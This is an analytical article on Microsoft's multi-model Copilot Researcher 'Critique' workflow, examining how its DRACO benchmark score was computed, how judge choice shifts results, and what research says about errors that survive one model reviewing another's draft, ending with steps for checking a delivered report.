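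DRACO uses questions that real people wanted answered, so it is a better guide to ordinary use than a set of puzzles would be. It still differs from office work. The expanded tasks are far more explicit than most prompts, and Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they may be over-specified. Each task is a single exchange, so an agent gets no credit for asking a good clarifying question. The tasks also concern public information, whereas Researcher also relies on emails and company documents. Pareekh Jain, who runs Pareekh Consulting, called Microsoft's result "a best-case test" because real company data contains conflicting information and outdated documents, according to longform.social's *Microsoft adds multi-model AI to Copilot Researcher, raising accuracy stakes* (2026).

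### How experts wrote the rubrics

Each task has its own rubric. Twenty-six specialists, among them doctors, lawyers, financial analysts and software engineers, wrote the rubrics with help from a language model. A first draft usually took 45 to 60 minutes. A second expert then proposed changes, and finally two more people checked the result.

Between those reviews, the team tested each task's difficulty by running Perplexity Deep Research on it. If Perplexity scored above 90%, they sent the task back to the first expert for revision. This happened to about 45% of the tasks.

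That step may have put Perplexity at a slight disadvantage. The team had started from requests where someone was dissatisfied with Perplexity's agent, and then revised the tasks on which the agent did too well. A rival with different weaknesses would not have faced the same selection. The effect may be small, because the product had changed by the time of the published tests. But it would tend to make any newcomer, including Researcher, look better in comparison with Perplexity.

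A finished rubric has 39.3 criteria on average, on four axes:

| Axis | Criteria per task | Of which negative | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 20.5 | 0.4 | Facts the report must state correctly |
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 8.6 | 1.1 | Synthesis, trade-offs, useful guidance |
| Presentation quality | 5.6 | 1.8 | Terminology, structure, readability, objective tone |
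| Citation quality | 4.8 | 0.9 | Citations to primary sources |

A negative criterion describes a fault, such as including unsupported claims, and the report loses points if it has that fault. Each criterion has a weight. A fact can be worth up to 20 points, and faults outside medicine typically deduct 10 to 25. Dangerous medical advice can deduct 500, enough to cancel all the points the report earns elsewhere.

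The accuracy axis has about 50 times as many positive criteria as negative ones, so DRACO measures accuracy mainly by whether a report contains the right facts, and much less by whether the report also contains wrong ones.

### Turning verdicts into a score

An LLM judge reads the report and gives each criterion a verdict of "met" or "unmet", with a short justification. The score for the task follows from the weights:

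Raw score = the sum of the weights of all criteria marked "met"

Normalized score = 100 × raw score ÷ the sum of all positive weights

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 100 counts as 100. The benchmark score is the average over the 100 tasks. Zhong and colleagues also give a pass rate, which is the unweighted share of criteria that the report handled correctly.

Take the invented question about the German market for office coffee machines. Suppose a report gives the correct market size and rental share and cites the trade association, but states that the market grew by 8%, which is the figure for all coffee machines. A small rubric might score it like this:

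| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the office market as about €340 million | +10 | Met | 10 |
| Gives growth in the office market as about 3% | +10 | Unmet | 0 |
| States that about 60% of new machines were rented | +5 | Met | 5 |
| Cites the trade association's annual report | +5 | Met | 5 |
| Presents a figure for all coffee machines as one for office machines | −6 | Met | −6 |

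"Met" on the last line counts against the report, because it means that the judge found the fault. The raw score is 14 and the positive weights add up to 30, so the normalized score is 46.7. The pass rate is 60%, because the report passed three of the five criteria.

If Claude corrected the growth rate to 3%, the score would rise to 100. If it could not find the right number and deleted the sentence, the report would avoid the penalty and score 66.7. The deletion raises the score only because this rubric has a negative criterion for that mistake. Without one, a wrong growth rate and a missing one would both earn zero points. Most factual criteria in DRACO have no matching penalty, so a reviewer that removes a false number will often get no credit for it. Removing an invented claim about a subject the rubric doesn't mention, such as how often German offices replace their machines, would also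 leave the score unchanged, even though the claim could mislead the manager.

A score of 57.4 therefore means that the reports earned, on average, 57.4% of the available points after penalties. It isn't the percentage of a report that is true, because many of the lost points will be for things the reports never mentioned.

### Microsoft's result

Anand reported that Researcher with Critique beat Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6 by 7.0 points, with a standard error of 1.90. He put the gain at 13.88%, which comes from dividing 7.0 by 50.4.

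The standard error describes how much the gain might vary with a different sample of similar tasks. An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side:

7.0 ± 1.96 × 1.90 = 7.0 ± 3.7, or from about 3.3 to 10.7 points

That is between 6.5% and 21% of Perplexity's score. The data are good evidence that Researcher was ahead on this test, but 100 tasks are too few to justify the second decimal place in 13.88%.

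The interval could also be too narrow. Anand took the rival scores from Perplexity's paper, so the 1.90 may reflect only the variation in Researcher's own results. If Perplexity's average is equally uncertain and the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference rises to about 2.7 and the interval runs from 1.7 to 12.3 points, which would still put Researcher ahead. Neither interval accounts for how the choice of judge might affect the scores.

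Microsoft also reported gains on each axis, which longform.social quotes from the launch post: 3.33 points for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation quality and 2.58 for factual accuracy. Microsoft said every gain was statistically significant in a paired t-test (p < 0.0001). This test compares two systems task by task, and a p-value that low means chance alone would very rarely produce so large a difference.

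*Microsoft's Multi-Model Researcher* (SolaScript, 2026), an AI-written summary of the launch post, describes the gain in citation quality as modest. It reports that the improvement was statistically significant in eight of the ten domains. The exceptions were academic research and "needle in a haystack", where results varied widely from task to task.

The second exception makes sense, since GPT does the searching. If GPT researches the wrong treehouses, Claude can improve the writing, but the report still won't earn the points for naming the designer. Still, a non-significant result in a small group of variable tasks doesn't show that the review had no effect on them.

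Accuracy shows the smallest of the three published axis gains, although it matters most to someone worried about wrong figures. If the 2.58 gain is on the usual scale of 0 to 100 and all criteria carry equal weight, it amounts to about half a criterion out of 20.5. Critique would then add roughly one more correct fact to every second report.

### How much depends on the judge

Perplexity's paper reports a score of 70.5 for its agent, which can't be compared directly with Researcher's 57.4 because different models judged them. Zhong and colleagues used Google's Gemini-3-Pro for the paper's main results, then repeated the scoring with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Sonnet-4.5. Microsoft used GPT-5.2, and the rival scores in its chart, which Microsoft describes as ranging from 25.3 to 50.4, match the paper's GPT-5.2 results.

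| System | GPT-5.2 as judge | Sonnet-4.5 as judge | Gemini-3-Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher with Critique (Microsoft's test) | 57.4 | – | – |
| Perplexity's agent on Opus 4.6 | 50.4 | 75.5 | 70.5 |
| Perplexity's agent on Opus 4.5 | 43.3 | 70.3 | 67.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search and code tools | 42.7 | 70.1 | 59.8 |
| Google's Gemini agent | 37.8 | 61.4 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search and code tools | 31.9 | 58.7 | 46.7 |
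| OpenAI's agent on o3 | 31.7 | 49.4 | 52.1 |
| OpenAI's agent on o4-mini | 25.3 | 41.7 | 41.9 |

Perplexity's agent with Opus 4.6 ranks first among the paper's systems under all three judges, but its score varies by 25 points depending on the judge, more than three times Researcher's lead. The ranking of the top four systems is stable, but the paper's description of the ranking as stable doesn't hold lower down, where OpenAI's o3 agent beats Claude Opus 4.5 by 5.4 points under Gemini-3-Pro and loses to it by 9.3 under Sonnet-4.5.

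Microsoft was right to compare scores from the same judge, GPT-5.2. But the scores are fully comparable only if Microsoft also used the paper's grading prompt and settings, which turned off the judge's extended reasoning.

GPT-5.2 gives the lowest scores of the three judges, so the same lead in points becomes a larger percentage. A lead of 7.0 points is 13.9% of 50.4 but only 9.9% of 70.5. The lead in points could also change with the judge. When Perplexity moved its agent from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the score rose by 7.1 points under GPT-5.2, 5.2 under Sonnet-4.5 and 3.3 under Gemini-3-Pro. Researcher's lead over Perplexity under GPT-5.2 is therefore about as large as the gain from that one upgrade. Under Gemini-3-Pro, the lead might have been much smaller, or there might have been none.

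A DRACO score measures the points a report collected, including points for style and citations, so one system can score twice as high as another without making half as many errors. TechRadar's *When intelligence and trust move together, AI stops being an experiment* nevertheless describes Researcher with Critique as more than twice as reliable as OpenAI's agent on o4-mini, based on their scores of 57.4 and 25.3.

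By contrast, running the same judge again changes the scores very little. In the paper's main results, five rounds of grading by Gemini-3-Pro produced standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4 points. But a judge with stable scores can still consistently grade lower than a human expert would, or grade a certain kind of report higher.

### Whether a GPT judge favours GPT's drafts

The judge, GPT-5.2, comes from the same company as the model that writes Critique's drafts, while the agent that Researcher beat runs on Claude. If GPT-5.2 gives higher scores to reports with the style or habits of related models, Researcher could have gained points that a neutral judge would not have given.

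LLM judges are known to have biases. *Skewed Score*, a paper on the website of the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that their reliability is mixed and that they may have systematic biases that depend on the type of response, the subject and the scoring method. RAND, a research organisation that compared five ways of grading with rubrics, noted that existing methods are biased and agree poorly with experts, especially in specialised fields. Neither finding establishes that a GPT judge favours text written by GPT.

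Perplexity's table allows a more direct but rough check, because it includes agents from all three companies that made the judges. Claude Opus 4.6 leads Gemini Deep Research by 8.7 points when Anthropic's Sonnet-4.5 is the judge, by 4.9 when OpenAI's model is, and by only 0.8 when Google's Gemini-3-Pro is. This pattern would be expected if Sonnet-4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro each favored agents from their own company. It could also arise without such favoritism, for example if Sonnet-4.5 gives more weight to something that Claude does well.

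The table doesn't show GPT-5.2 favoring OpenAI's agents. Relative to Perplexity's leading agent, GPT-5.2 scored them lower than Sonnet-4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro did. OpenAI's o3 agent got 63% of the Perplexity agent's score under GPT-5.2, 65% under Sonnet-4.5 and 74% under Gemini-3-Pro. For o4-mini, the figures were 50%, 55% and 59%.

This is somewhat reassuring, but o3 is an older model, and GPT-5.2 might judge drafts differently if they came from a newer model that resembles it more closely. Claude also produces the final version in Critique, so the judged report may be mostly GPT's prose with a few corrections or a text that Claude has largely rewritten. If Claude has rewritten most of it, both reports in the comparison would read like Claude's work, and a preference for GPT's style would matter much less.

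Scoring the same Researcher reports with other judges would be a cheap way to find out. Gemini-3-Pro would have been the best choice, since neither Critique nor the Perplexity agent it beat uses Gemini as its main writing model. But Gemini-3-Pro is no longer available, according to Steel.dev's *DRACO* (2026), a leaderboard that collects scores on the benchmark. A new comparison would need a different judge for both systems, or human experts.

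### What the 13.8% compares

Microsoft announced that Researcher "now scores 13.8% higher" on DRACO. The word "now" suggests a comparison with Researcher before Critique. Axios reported that the approach enabled the agent to score 13.8% higher, and GeekWire's *GPT drafts, Claude critiques* reported that it "has led to a 13.8% improvement". Anand's chart caption specifies that the gain is over Perplexity Deep Research and that every result except Researcher's comes from the paper.

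The comparison is therefore between two whole products. Researcher and Perplexity's agent differ in their models, search engines, instructions and running time, and any of these could account for part of the 7.0 points. Perplexity's agent took about four minutes per task on average, while Researcher takes 10 to 45 minutes on highly complex questions. Researcher may well have searched more thoroughly before Claude received the draft, though extra time doesn't guarantee a better report. OpenAI's o3 agent took 30 minutes and did worse than Perplexity's under every judge.

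The OpenAI agents in the chart are also older, dating from June 2025, nine months before Critique. TechRadar pointed out that Microsoft didn't compare Critique with newer models working alone, such as GPT-5.4. If Researcher used a recent GPT model to write its drafts, that model might have beaten the older agents without Claude's help.

The timing also gave Microsoft an advantage. Perplexity published the benchmark in February, and Microsoft announced its result at the end of March, so anyone building a deep research agent had several weeks to study the tasks and adjust their product to suit them. There is no evidence that Microsoft did this. But the test suits Critique's design anyway, because Critique's review checks for complete coverage, well-supported claims and good citations, which are close to the criteria in DRACO's rubrics.

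To measure what Claude's review adds, Microsoft would have to run Researcher on the same tasks with and without the review, keeping everything else the same. Zhong and colleagues recommend this kind of study, called an ablation, because their own results can't show which part of an agent is responsible for its score. A third version, in which GPT reviews its own draft with the same rubric, would show whether the gain depends on using another company's model. Suppose Researcher scored 54 with no review, 57 with Claude's review and 56 with GPT's. Claude's review would add 3 points, 2 of which would come from having any review at all.

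Microsoft's chart has no bar for Researcher without Critique, and the press reports on the result don't give a score for it. However, Constellation Research's *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher agent goes multi-model* (2026) quotes the launch post as saying that Critique "exceeds traditional single model approaches". A similar claim in Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* comes directly after one about leading every system tested, so "single-model approaches" there could just mean the rival products. The Tech Outlook's *Microsoft introduces two new multi-model capabilities in Microsoft 365 Copilot's Researcher* reports that Researcher with Critique scored higher than "the single-model approach" across the ten domains, which sounds more like Researcher's own earlier design.

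### What the axis gains suggest

The gains on the separate axes provide a clue to the missing score, because they don't fit the 7.0-point lead over Perplexity.

The paper scores each axis from 0 to 100, and the overall score is close to a weighted average of the four. A gain in the overall score should therefore lie between the smallest and largest axis gains. This holds for the paper's own results. Under Gemini-3-Pro, Perplexity's leading agent beats Gemini Deep Research by 13.0, 6.1, 3.2 and 13.1 points on the four axes, and by 11.5 overall. Microsoft's overall gain of 7.0 is more than twice its largest axis gain, 3.33, so it can't be a weighted average of the axis gains.

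The gains don't seem to be the points each axis contributes to the total, because those should add up to 7.0. The three published gains already add up to 8.95, and the gain in citations would raise the sum further.

The simplest explanation is that the axis gains and the 7.0 points have different baselines. This is an inference, but two other details support it. The paper gives axis scores only under Gemini-3-Pro, so Microsoft could not have taken Perplexity's axis scores under GPT-5.2 from it. A paired t-test also needs each system's score on every task, and the paper's tables contain only averages. Microsoft could easily have had both kinds of scores for its own product.

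The significance levels fit this too. A lead of 7.0 with a standard error of 1.90 gives a p-value of about 0.0004, which is strong evidence but doesn't reach the 0.0001 that Microsoft reported for every axis. The smaller axis gains would need standard errors of about 0.8 points or less to reach that level across 100 tasks. The domain results raise the same problem. With about ten tasks in a typical domain and as much variation as the 1.90 implies, a domain would need a gain of around 14 points to be significant at the usual 5% level. Gains that large could hardly have occurred in eight out of ten domains when the average gain was 7.0.

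If Microsoft scored GPT's draft and then Claude's revision of the same draft, much of this variation would disappear. Most verdicts would be identical, so even a small improvement would be easy to detect. Another possibility is that Microsoft ran each task several times and counted every run as a separate observation, which would make the p-values look stronger than 100 tasks can justify.

Suppose that the baseline was Researcher without Critique, that the judge was GPT-5.2 throughout, and that the axis gains are on the usual scale. Weighting them by the number of criteria on each axis, with about 1 point for the modest gain in citations, gives an overall gain of about 2.6 points:

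| System | Approximate score | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Deep Research (Opus 4.6) | 50.4 | Published |
| Researcher without Critique | 54.8 | Inferred |
| Researcher with Critique | 57.4 | Published |

On these assumptions, Researcher was already 4.4 points ahead of Perplexity before Claude reviewed the draft, and the review improved Researcher's score by about 5%, not 13.8%. That improvement would still be worth adding about 20% to the cost. It would also be better evidence for Critique than the headline figure, because it would come only from the review, while the headline figure also includes the effects of other differences between the two products.

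The gains could also be read as contributions to the total score. Critique would then have added at least 8.95 points, and Researcher without it would have scored 48.5 or less, below Perplexity. This reading seems less likely because presentation accounts for only about 14% of the criteria, so its own score would have had to rise by about 21 points to add 3.04 to the total. But the published figures don't rule it out, and Microsoft could settle the question by publishing one more number.

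### Later scores on DRACO

Scores much higher than 57.4 have appeared since March. By 23 June 2026, Steel.dev listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 at 86.4, Claude Opus 4.8 at 80.4 and the Chinese company MiniMax's M3 at 73.2. The models' developers reported all three results, using Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge. None of the scores on the leaderboard used GPT-5.2 as the judge, so none can be compared directly with Microsoft's result.

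Opus 4.8's scores show how misleading such a comparison would be. The model scored 80.4 in Anthropic's test but 58.8 in one by OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models. OpenRouter used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the judge. Opus 4.8 would be far ahead of Critique on the first score but almost equal to it on the second. Neither comparison is sound, and the model may also have had different tools and computing budgets in the two tests.

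Scores from the same judge and a similar setup are easier to compare. On that basis, Anthropic's models rose from 77.7 with Opus 4.7 to 86.4 with Mythos 5, both at maximum effort and with a budget of about a million tokens. Steel.dev cautions that an Anthropic judge may favour Anthropic's models, but that would affect both scores. Single models have evidently kept improving on these tasks. Microsoft's claim to lead every deep research system it evaluated covered only the systems in Perplexity's February paper, and Researcher with Critique doesn't appear on the June leaderboard.

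## Which errors survive the review and how to check a delivered report

Microsoft has not published a hallucination rate for Critique. Nicole Herskowitz told Reuters that combining models would keep hallucinations in check, and Microsoft's support page calls the result "more reliable and easier to trust", but neither statement includes a figure. Pareekh Jain was more cautious, telling the trade press that Critique "reduces errors but does not eliminate them", as longform.social reported.

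The nearest thing to a rate is the gain of 2.58 points in factual accuracy on DRACO. Anand's launch post gives single-model Researcher as the baseline for that gain, which confirms what the axis scores suggested. But it measures something else:

Hallucination rate = false or unsupported claims ÷ all claims in the report

Rubric accuracy = expected facts the report gets right ÷ all expected facts

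Suppose a report makes 100 claims, 10 of them false, and contains 10 of the 20 facts that a rubric lists. If Claude adds one more of the listed facts, rubric accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, but the report still has 10 false claims. If Claude instead deletes false claims that the rubric doesn't cover, the score stays at 50%.

### How many errors a review leaves

A review can correct GPT's mistakes, but it can also introduce new ones.

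In this invented example, GPT's draft makes 100 factual claims, 10 of them wrong. Claude corrects 6 of those 10, but it also misreads two passages and makes 2 of the 90 correct claims wrong. The delivered report therefore has 10 − 6 + 2 = 6 wrong claims, which is 40% fewer than the draft, even though Claude corrects 60% of the original errors.

A review therefore helps only if it fixes more errors than it introduces. Let p be the share of the draft's claims that are wrong, f the share of wrong claims that the reviewer fixes, and s the share of correct claims that it spoils. The review helps when:

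f × p > s × (1 − p)

In the example, f is 60% and s is about 2.2%. At those rates, the review adds as many errors as it removes when p is about 3.6%. A draft with only 2 wrong claims in 100 would have about 3 after review. A reviewer that improves poor drafts can therefore make a good one worse, so as GPT's drafts get better, Claude has to introduce fewer errors for the review to be worth running.

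Shared errors reduce f. Suppose Claude fixes every error except those it would have made itself, and still spoils two correct claims:

| Wrong claims in the draft | Of which Claude shares | Fixed | Spoiled | Wrong claims delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 11 |

If the models share eight of the ten errors, the review achieves nothing. This count also leaves out any errors in new claims that Claude writes.

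### Mistakes that both models make

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the wrong answers of several hundred models. In one of its datasets, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match only a third of the time. More accurate models also made more similar errors, which is a drawback when pairing two of the best.

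The overlap was even larger in a test of 15 models on Colombian law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer. Yet a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's score of 90.5%.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. Some of the overlap is unavoidable, because everyone gets surprising events wrong. But *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also found GPT-4.1 and Claude models confidently giving the same wrong answers to some difficult science questions. That sample had only 46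 questions, so it is weak evidence of how common such errors are.

In all four studies, the models answered questions separately and didn't review each other's drafts. A reviewer that has the cited page can spot a wrong figure without already knowing the right one. The results therefore apply most directly to Critique if Claude sees only the draft, and much less if it can open the sources.

### One model reviewing another's work

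*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like Critique, though it used programming problems instead of research questions. GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 problems of medium or high difficulty. Claude Opus 4.7 received each problem with GPT's draft and returned either the draft unchanged or a revised program. Claude could not run the code. Hidden tests then checked whether the final program worked.

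GPT's drafts passed on 83 problems (71.6%). After Claude's review, 104 passed (89.7%). Claude fixed 26 of the 33 failing drafts and broke 5 of the 83 working ones, so f was 79% and s was 6%.

When GPT reviewed its own drafts under the same instructions, the number of passes rose from 83 to 98. Using Claude as the reviewer added six more passes, so most of the benefit didn't require a second company's model. Claude was the better programmer, solving 106 problems by itself. Its review may have helped because it was the stronger model and not because it was a different one, and Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't fully separate the two explanations.

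They also read some of the changes and found that helpful reviews tended to repair one fault and keep the rest of the draft, while harmful ones tended to throw away working code and start again. They did not count how often each happened, but the pattern supports Anand's rule that the reviewer should not become a second author. Small edits could also do damage, as when GPT reviewed its own working program and deleted a check for an unusual input. The equivalent in a report would be deleting "excluding household machines" to make a sentence read better.

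Critique probably fixes a smaller share of factual errors than Claude did of programming errors. The problem statement and the code contained everything needed to find a bug, but a reviewer can't tell from a draft alone that a market grew by 3% and not 8%.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well models find errors in texts as well as code. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces, including Python functions, technical tutorials and scripts for talks, and planted five errors in each. Claude, GPT-5.4 and two Gemini models then looked for the 150 errors. In the main comparison, a new Claude session found 56 and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two separate Claude sessions together found 64 (42.7%).

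This is good evidence that different models notice partly different errors. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Neither reviewer in the mixed pair found the other 65 errors. The advantage of using different models was clearer on the tutorials, which are more like a research report than code is. Every arrangement with an outside model scored higher there than every arrangement in which Claude reviewed its own work.

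Song also counted 1,995 false alarms by the outside models. In 136 of them, the reviewer reported that a feature or tool didn't exist, possibly because it was missing from the reviewer's training data. In Critique, if GPT finds a product that came out last month and Claude assumes GPT made it up, the review could delete one of the most useful facts in the report.

Unlike in Critique, GPT reviewed Claude's work in the experiment, and the reviewers only listed problems without rewriting the text. A program decided which planted errors each reviewer had found, and it could count an error as found when a comment was on the right line but missed the actual error. Song also excluded one run of Claude reviewing its own work because that run's records were unreliable, and could not verify the other Claude records against raw output.

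### Damage done while revising

Revising a research report can leave citations that no longer match the text, a risk that code review doesn't have. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five deep research agents feedback on their reports and asked for a new version. When the feedback pointed out one missing item, the agents added it more than 90% of the time. But on average, the new version lost or weakened 31% of the rubric items that the first version had covered. When the agents were told only to reflect and revise, that share was between 8.5% and 20.5%.

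Chen and colleagues then gave the revision to a separate model with web search, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, a setup closer to Critique. On the reports that OpenAI's o4-mini agent had written, with feedback about one missing item, the separate reviser damaged 10.7% of the items already covered, compared with 29.6% when the agent revised its own work. The revised reports were also more complete than the originals, but the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell from 74.6% to about 44%.

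Such a large drop is unlikely in Critique. Qwen3-30B is a small model, and the feedback asked it to add material, whereas Claude's rubric calls for tighter citations. Microsoft also reported a modest gain in citation quality. Still, the experiment shows that a revision can make a report more complete but less well supported.

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) studied how much content models lose when they edit documents. They tested 19 models on documents from 52 fields, having each model make a change and then reverse it. One task was to split an accounting ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back in date order. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger, so any difference was damage.

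After 20 edits, the three best models had lost 25% of the content on average. That figure overstates the risk in Critique, where Claude apparently makes one pass. A better guide is the scores after two edits, when Claude 4.6 Opus had preserved 94.2% of the content and GPT 5.4 had preserved 94.3%.

Most of the damage came from a few serious failures. In 13.7% of Claude's runs, the score fell by at least 10 points within the first two edits, while many other rounds were nearly perfect. The best models tended to corrupt content, while weaker ones tended to delete it. A reader might notice a missing paragraph, but a changed number is harder to spot because it can look as plausible as the original.

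Microsoft's follow-up, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of how well AI products work. It puts the loss at 19–34% over 20 rounds for strong models and says that products can reduce it with verification loops and specialised tools. That is a fair objection to applying the 25% figure to Copilot. As Microsoft describes it, Critique is a verification step, but it checks GPT's draft, not Claude's edits.

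### Citations that don't support the claim

Many citations in deep research reports lead to a real page that doesn't support the sentence. Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, put 303 questions to nine public AI systems and recorded the results as of 27 August 2025. They split each answer into individual statements and had GPT-5 check every statement against every source the system had listed. These are some of the results:

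| System | Relevant statements that no listed source supported | Citations that supported their statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| You.com Deep Research | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 97.5% | 58.0% |

Copilot Think Deeper is a mode of Microsoft's public chatbot, not Researcher, so the 90.2% doesn't directly measure Critique. The row for GPT-5 deep research is probably the best guide to GPT's drafts. About one citation in five in those reports failed to support its statement, but no second model had reviewed them.

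The exact percentages may not be reliable. GPT-5's verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human checkers (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks). In the results for GPT-5 deep research, 87.5% of statements were relevant to the question, and 12.5% of the relevant statements lacked support. These two figures add up to exactly 100, as they do for two other systems in the study, although they measure different things and need not add up to 100. This may be a calculation error.

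Other studies also found frequent citation problems. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,649 citations to real papers and trial records in three models' biomedical answers. Of these, 37.4% fully supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. Partial support is easy to mistake for full support. For example, a source might report that a drug worked in adults under 50, while the sentence citing it says only that the drug works.

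An automatic checker may miss the same cases. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a checker set to catch 90% of bad citations in an easy test, where each claim came with an unrelated passage from the same paper. At the same setting, it caught only 37% of harder cases that people had labelled as unsupported. Claude may catch more errors than that checker, but the ones left after its review are also likely to be the harder ones.

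A citation can fully support its claim and still be out of date. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States. One set of reports used current information from December 2025, and another used nothing later than January 2025. An existing benchmark, whose judge could not search the web, scored both sets almost the same for comprehensiveness (50.02 and 50.04). A reviewer that checks only whether each claim matches its citation would also miss outdated information.

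### Evidence that GPT never found

The 100 claims in the earlier example all appear in the report, but a report can also mislead through what it leaves out. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) measured such omissions in 144 research tasks. For each task, it mapped related facts from Wikipedia and checked how many appeared in an agent's report, giving credit for both breadth and depth. The best of 16 agents, Claude Opus 5 with web search, scored 57.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.8%.

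These scores show how much two good agents can leave out. If GPT never opens a regulator's report that contradicts a company's press release, Claude may see nothing wrong with the press release. The scores don't mean that half of what a user needs is missing, though, because no report should include everything on Wikipedia about its subject. An older Claude model also helped select the facts and wrote the tasks, which may have favoured Claude.

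### Similar models and unclear responsibility

When Critique launched, Jain warned that if the two AIs are similar, "the reviewer might miss the same errors." GPT and Claude come from different companies, and Song's results show that they detect partly different things, but the studies of shared errors show that models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. The difference between the two models is most likely to help with errors a reviewer can find by reading the source, and least likely to help with false claims that both models learned in training.

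He also said that when something went wrong, it would be harder to know whether the generator, the reviewer or the system managing them had failed. Neil Shah, vice president for research at Counterpoint Research, argued that companies would need ways to trace how a multi-model system reached its output.

A single wrong sentence can be traced to the step that introduced it if the system keeps the right records. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), human checkers take a sentence from a finished report and look for its origin in the agent's plan, research notes and list of verified sources. If the notes have the right number and the report has the wrong one, the mistake happened during writing. In Critique, the same comparison would also need GPT's draft, which the user doesn't receive.

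*From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) instead proposes linking every key claim to the specific evidence for it. A log of what each model did isn't enough, because it may not show which passage supports which sentence. The links would be more useful than the log to the employee who has to present the report, because she needs to know before the meeting whether the figure is right and can find out later which model got it wrong. Her company's IT department needs the log too, because a search that keeps missing sources and a reviewer that keeps introducing errors into figures need different fixes.

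### Checking a delivered report

Opening a few citations at random is a weak test. If 6 of 100 claims are wrong, a random sample of 5 has a 73% chance of containing none of them. Even a sample of 20 would miss them all about a quarter of the time. It is better to start with the claims that would do the most harm if wrong.

1. Mark the claims that the decision depends on, usually three to five. Start with numbers, dates, legal statements and anything that compares two companies or products. If the report recommends entering a market, its size and growth rate come before the history of the industry.

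2. Open the citation for each marked claim. If the link doesn't work, treat the claim as unsupported until another source confirms it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that 3–13% of the web addresses cited by the systems it tested were fabricated. For an internal file, check that it is the final version.

3. Compare more than the number. The source should match the sentence on the unit, the period, the place and the group it covers. Read the paragraph around the figure and any notes under the table. That is how a reader would catch the wrong growth rate in the invented coffee machine report.

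4. Look for a newer or independent source for the one or two most important claims. This is the only step that can catch a claim that matches its source when the source itself is wrong or out of date.

5. Reread the original request and look for anything missing. Ask which source an expert would expect to see, such as a regulator's decision, a competitor's annual report or last month's sales file. If it is absent, search for it directly. When the decision is expensive, a Council run can provide a second search.

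Some signs suggest that the review failed, even before the user opens a source. The clearest is a key claim without a citation, since Claude's rubric requires one. The report may also skip part of the request without saying so. The summary may give a different number from the body, which can happen when a reviewer corrects a figure in only one place. A paragraph of general advice with no citations may be material that Claude added to fill a gap. Several citations that all lead back to the same press release count as one source.

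If one of the marked claims is wrong, the user should check every other claim that relies on the same source, and any calculation that uses the wrong figure. Correcting the sentence by hand is safer than asking Researcher to fix the error and regenerate the report, because the new version may change sentences the user has already checked.

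## The plan to let GPT review Claude's drafts

When Microsoft announced Critique on 30 March 2026, it said it expected the workflow "to be bidirectional in the future", as quoted in Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot’s Researcher Agent Now Uses GPT and Claude*. Reuters reported that this would allow GPT "to review Claude's drafts as well", and GeekWire described it as Claude drafting and GPT critiquing. None of them gave a date or explained how it would work. Anand didn't mention the plan in his longer post, though he wrote that the design offers "clear optionality across generator and reviewer roles".

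### Two designs the word could cover

"Bidirectional" could mean that the models swap roles between reports, so that Claude drafts some and GPT reviews those. It could also mean mutual review within a single report, where GPT drafts, Claude revises, and GPT checks the revision.

Role swapping is the likelier reading, but it isn't confirmed. The reported wording is that GPT would review "Claude's drafts", which is possible only if Claude writes a draft. In mutual review, GPT would mostly review Claude's edits to GPT's own text. Microsoft's own sentence is vaguer and could describe a report that passes back and forth.

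Swapping roles would mainly change the research, because Claude would decide what to search for and which documents to open. GPT could apply the existing rubric, and the process could still stop after one review. Microsoft would need to let the user choose which model writes the draft or have Auto choose for each question.

Critique has no step where another model checks what Claude adds or changes. Mutual review would add one, so if Claude replaced a correct growth rate with a wrong one, GPT could flag the error. Microsoft would then need a rule for ending the review. The models could stop after a fixed number of passes or when neither flags a problem, or a third model could settle any remaining disagreements.

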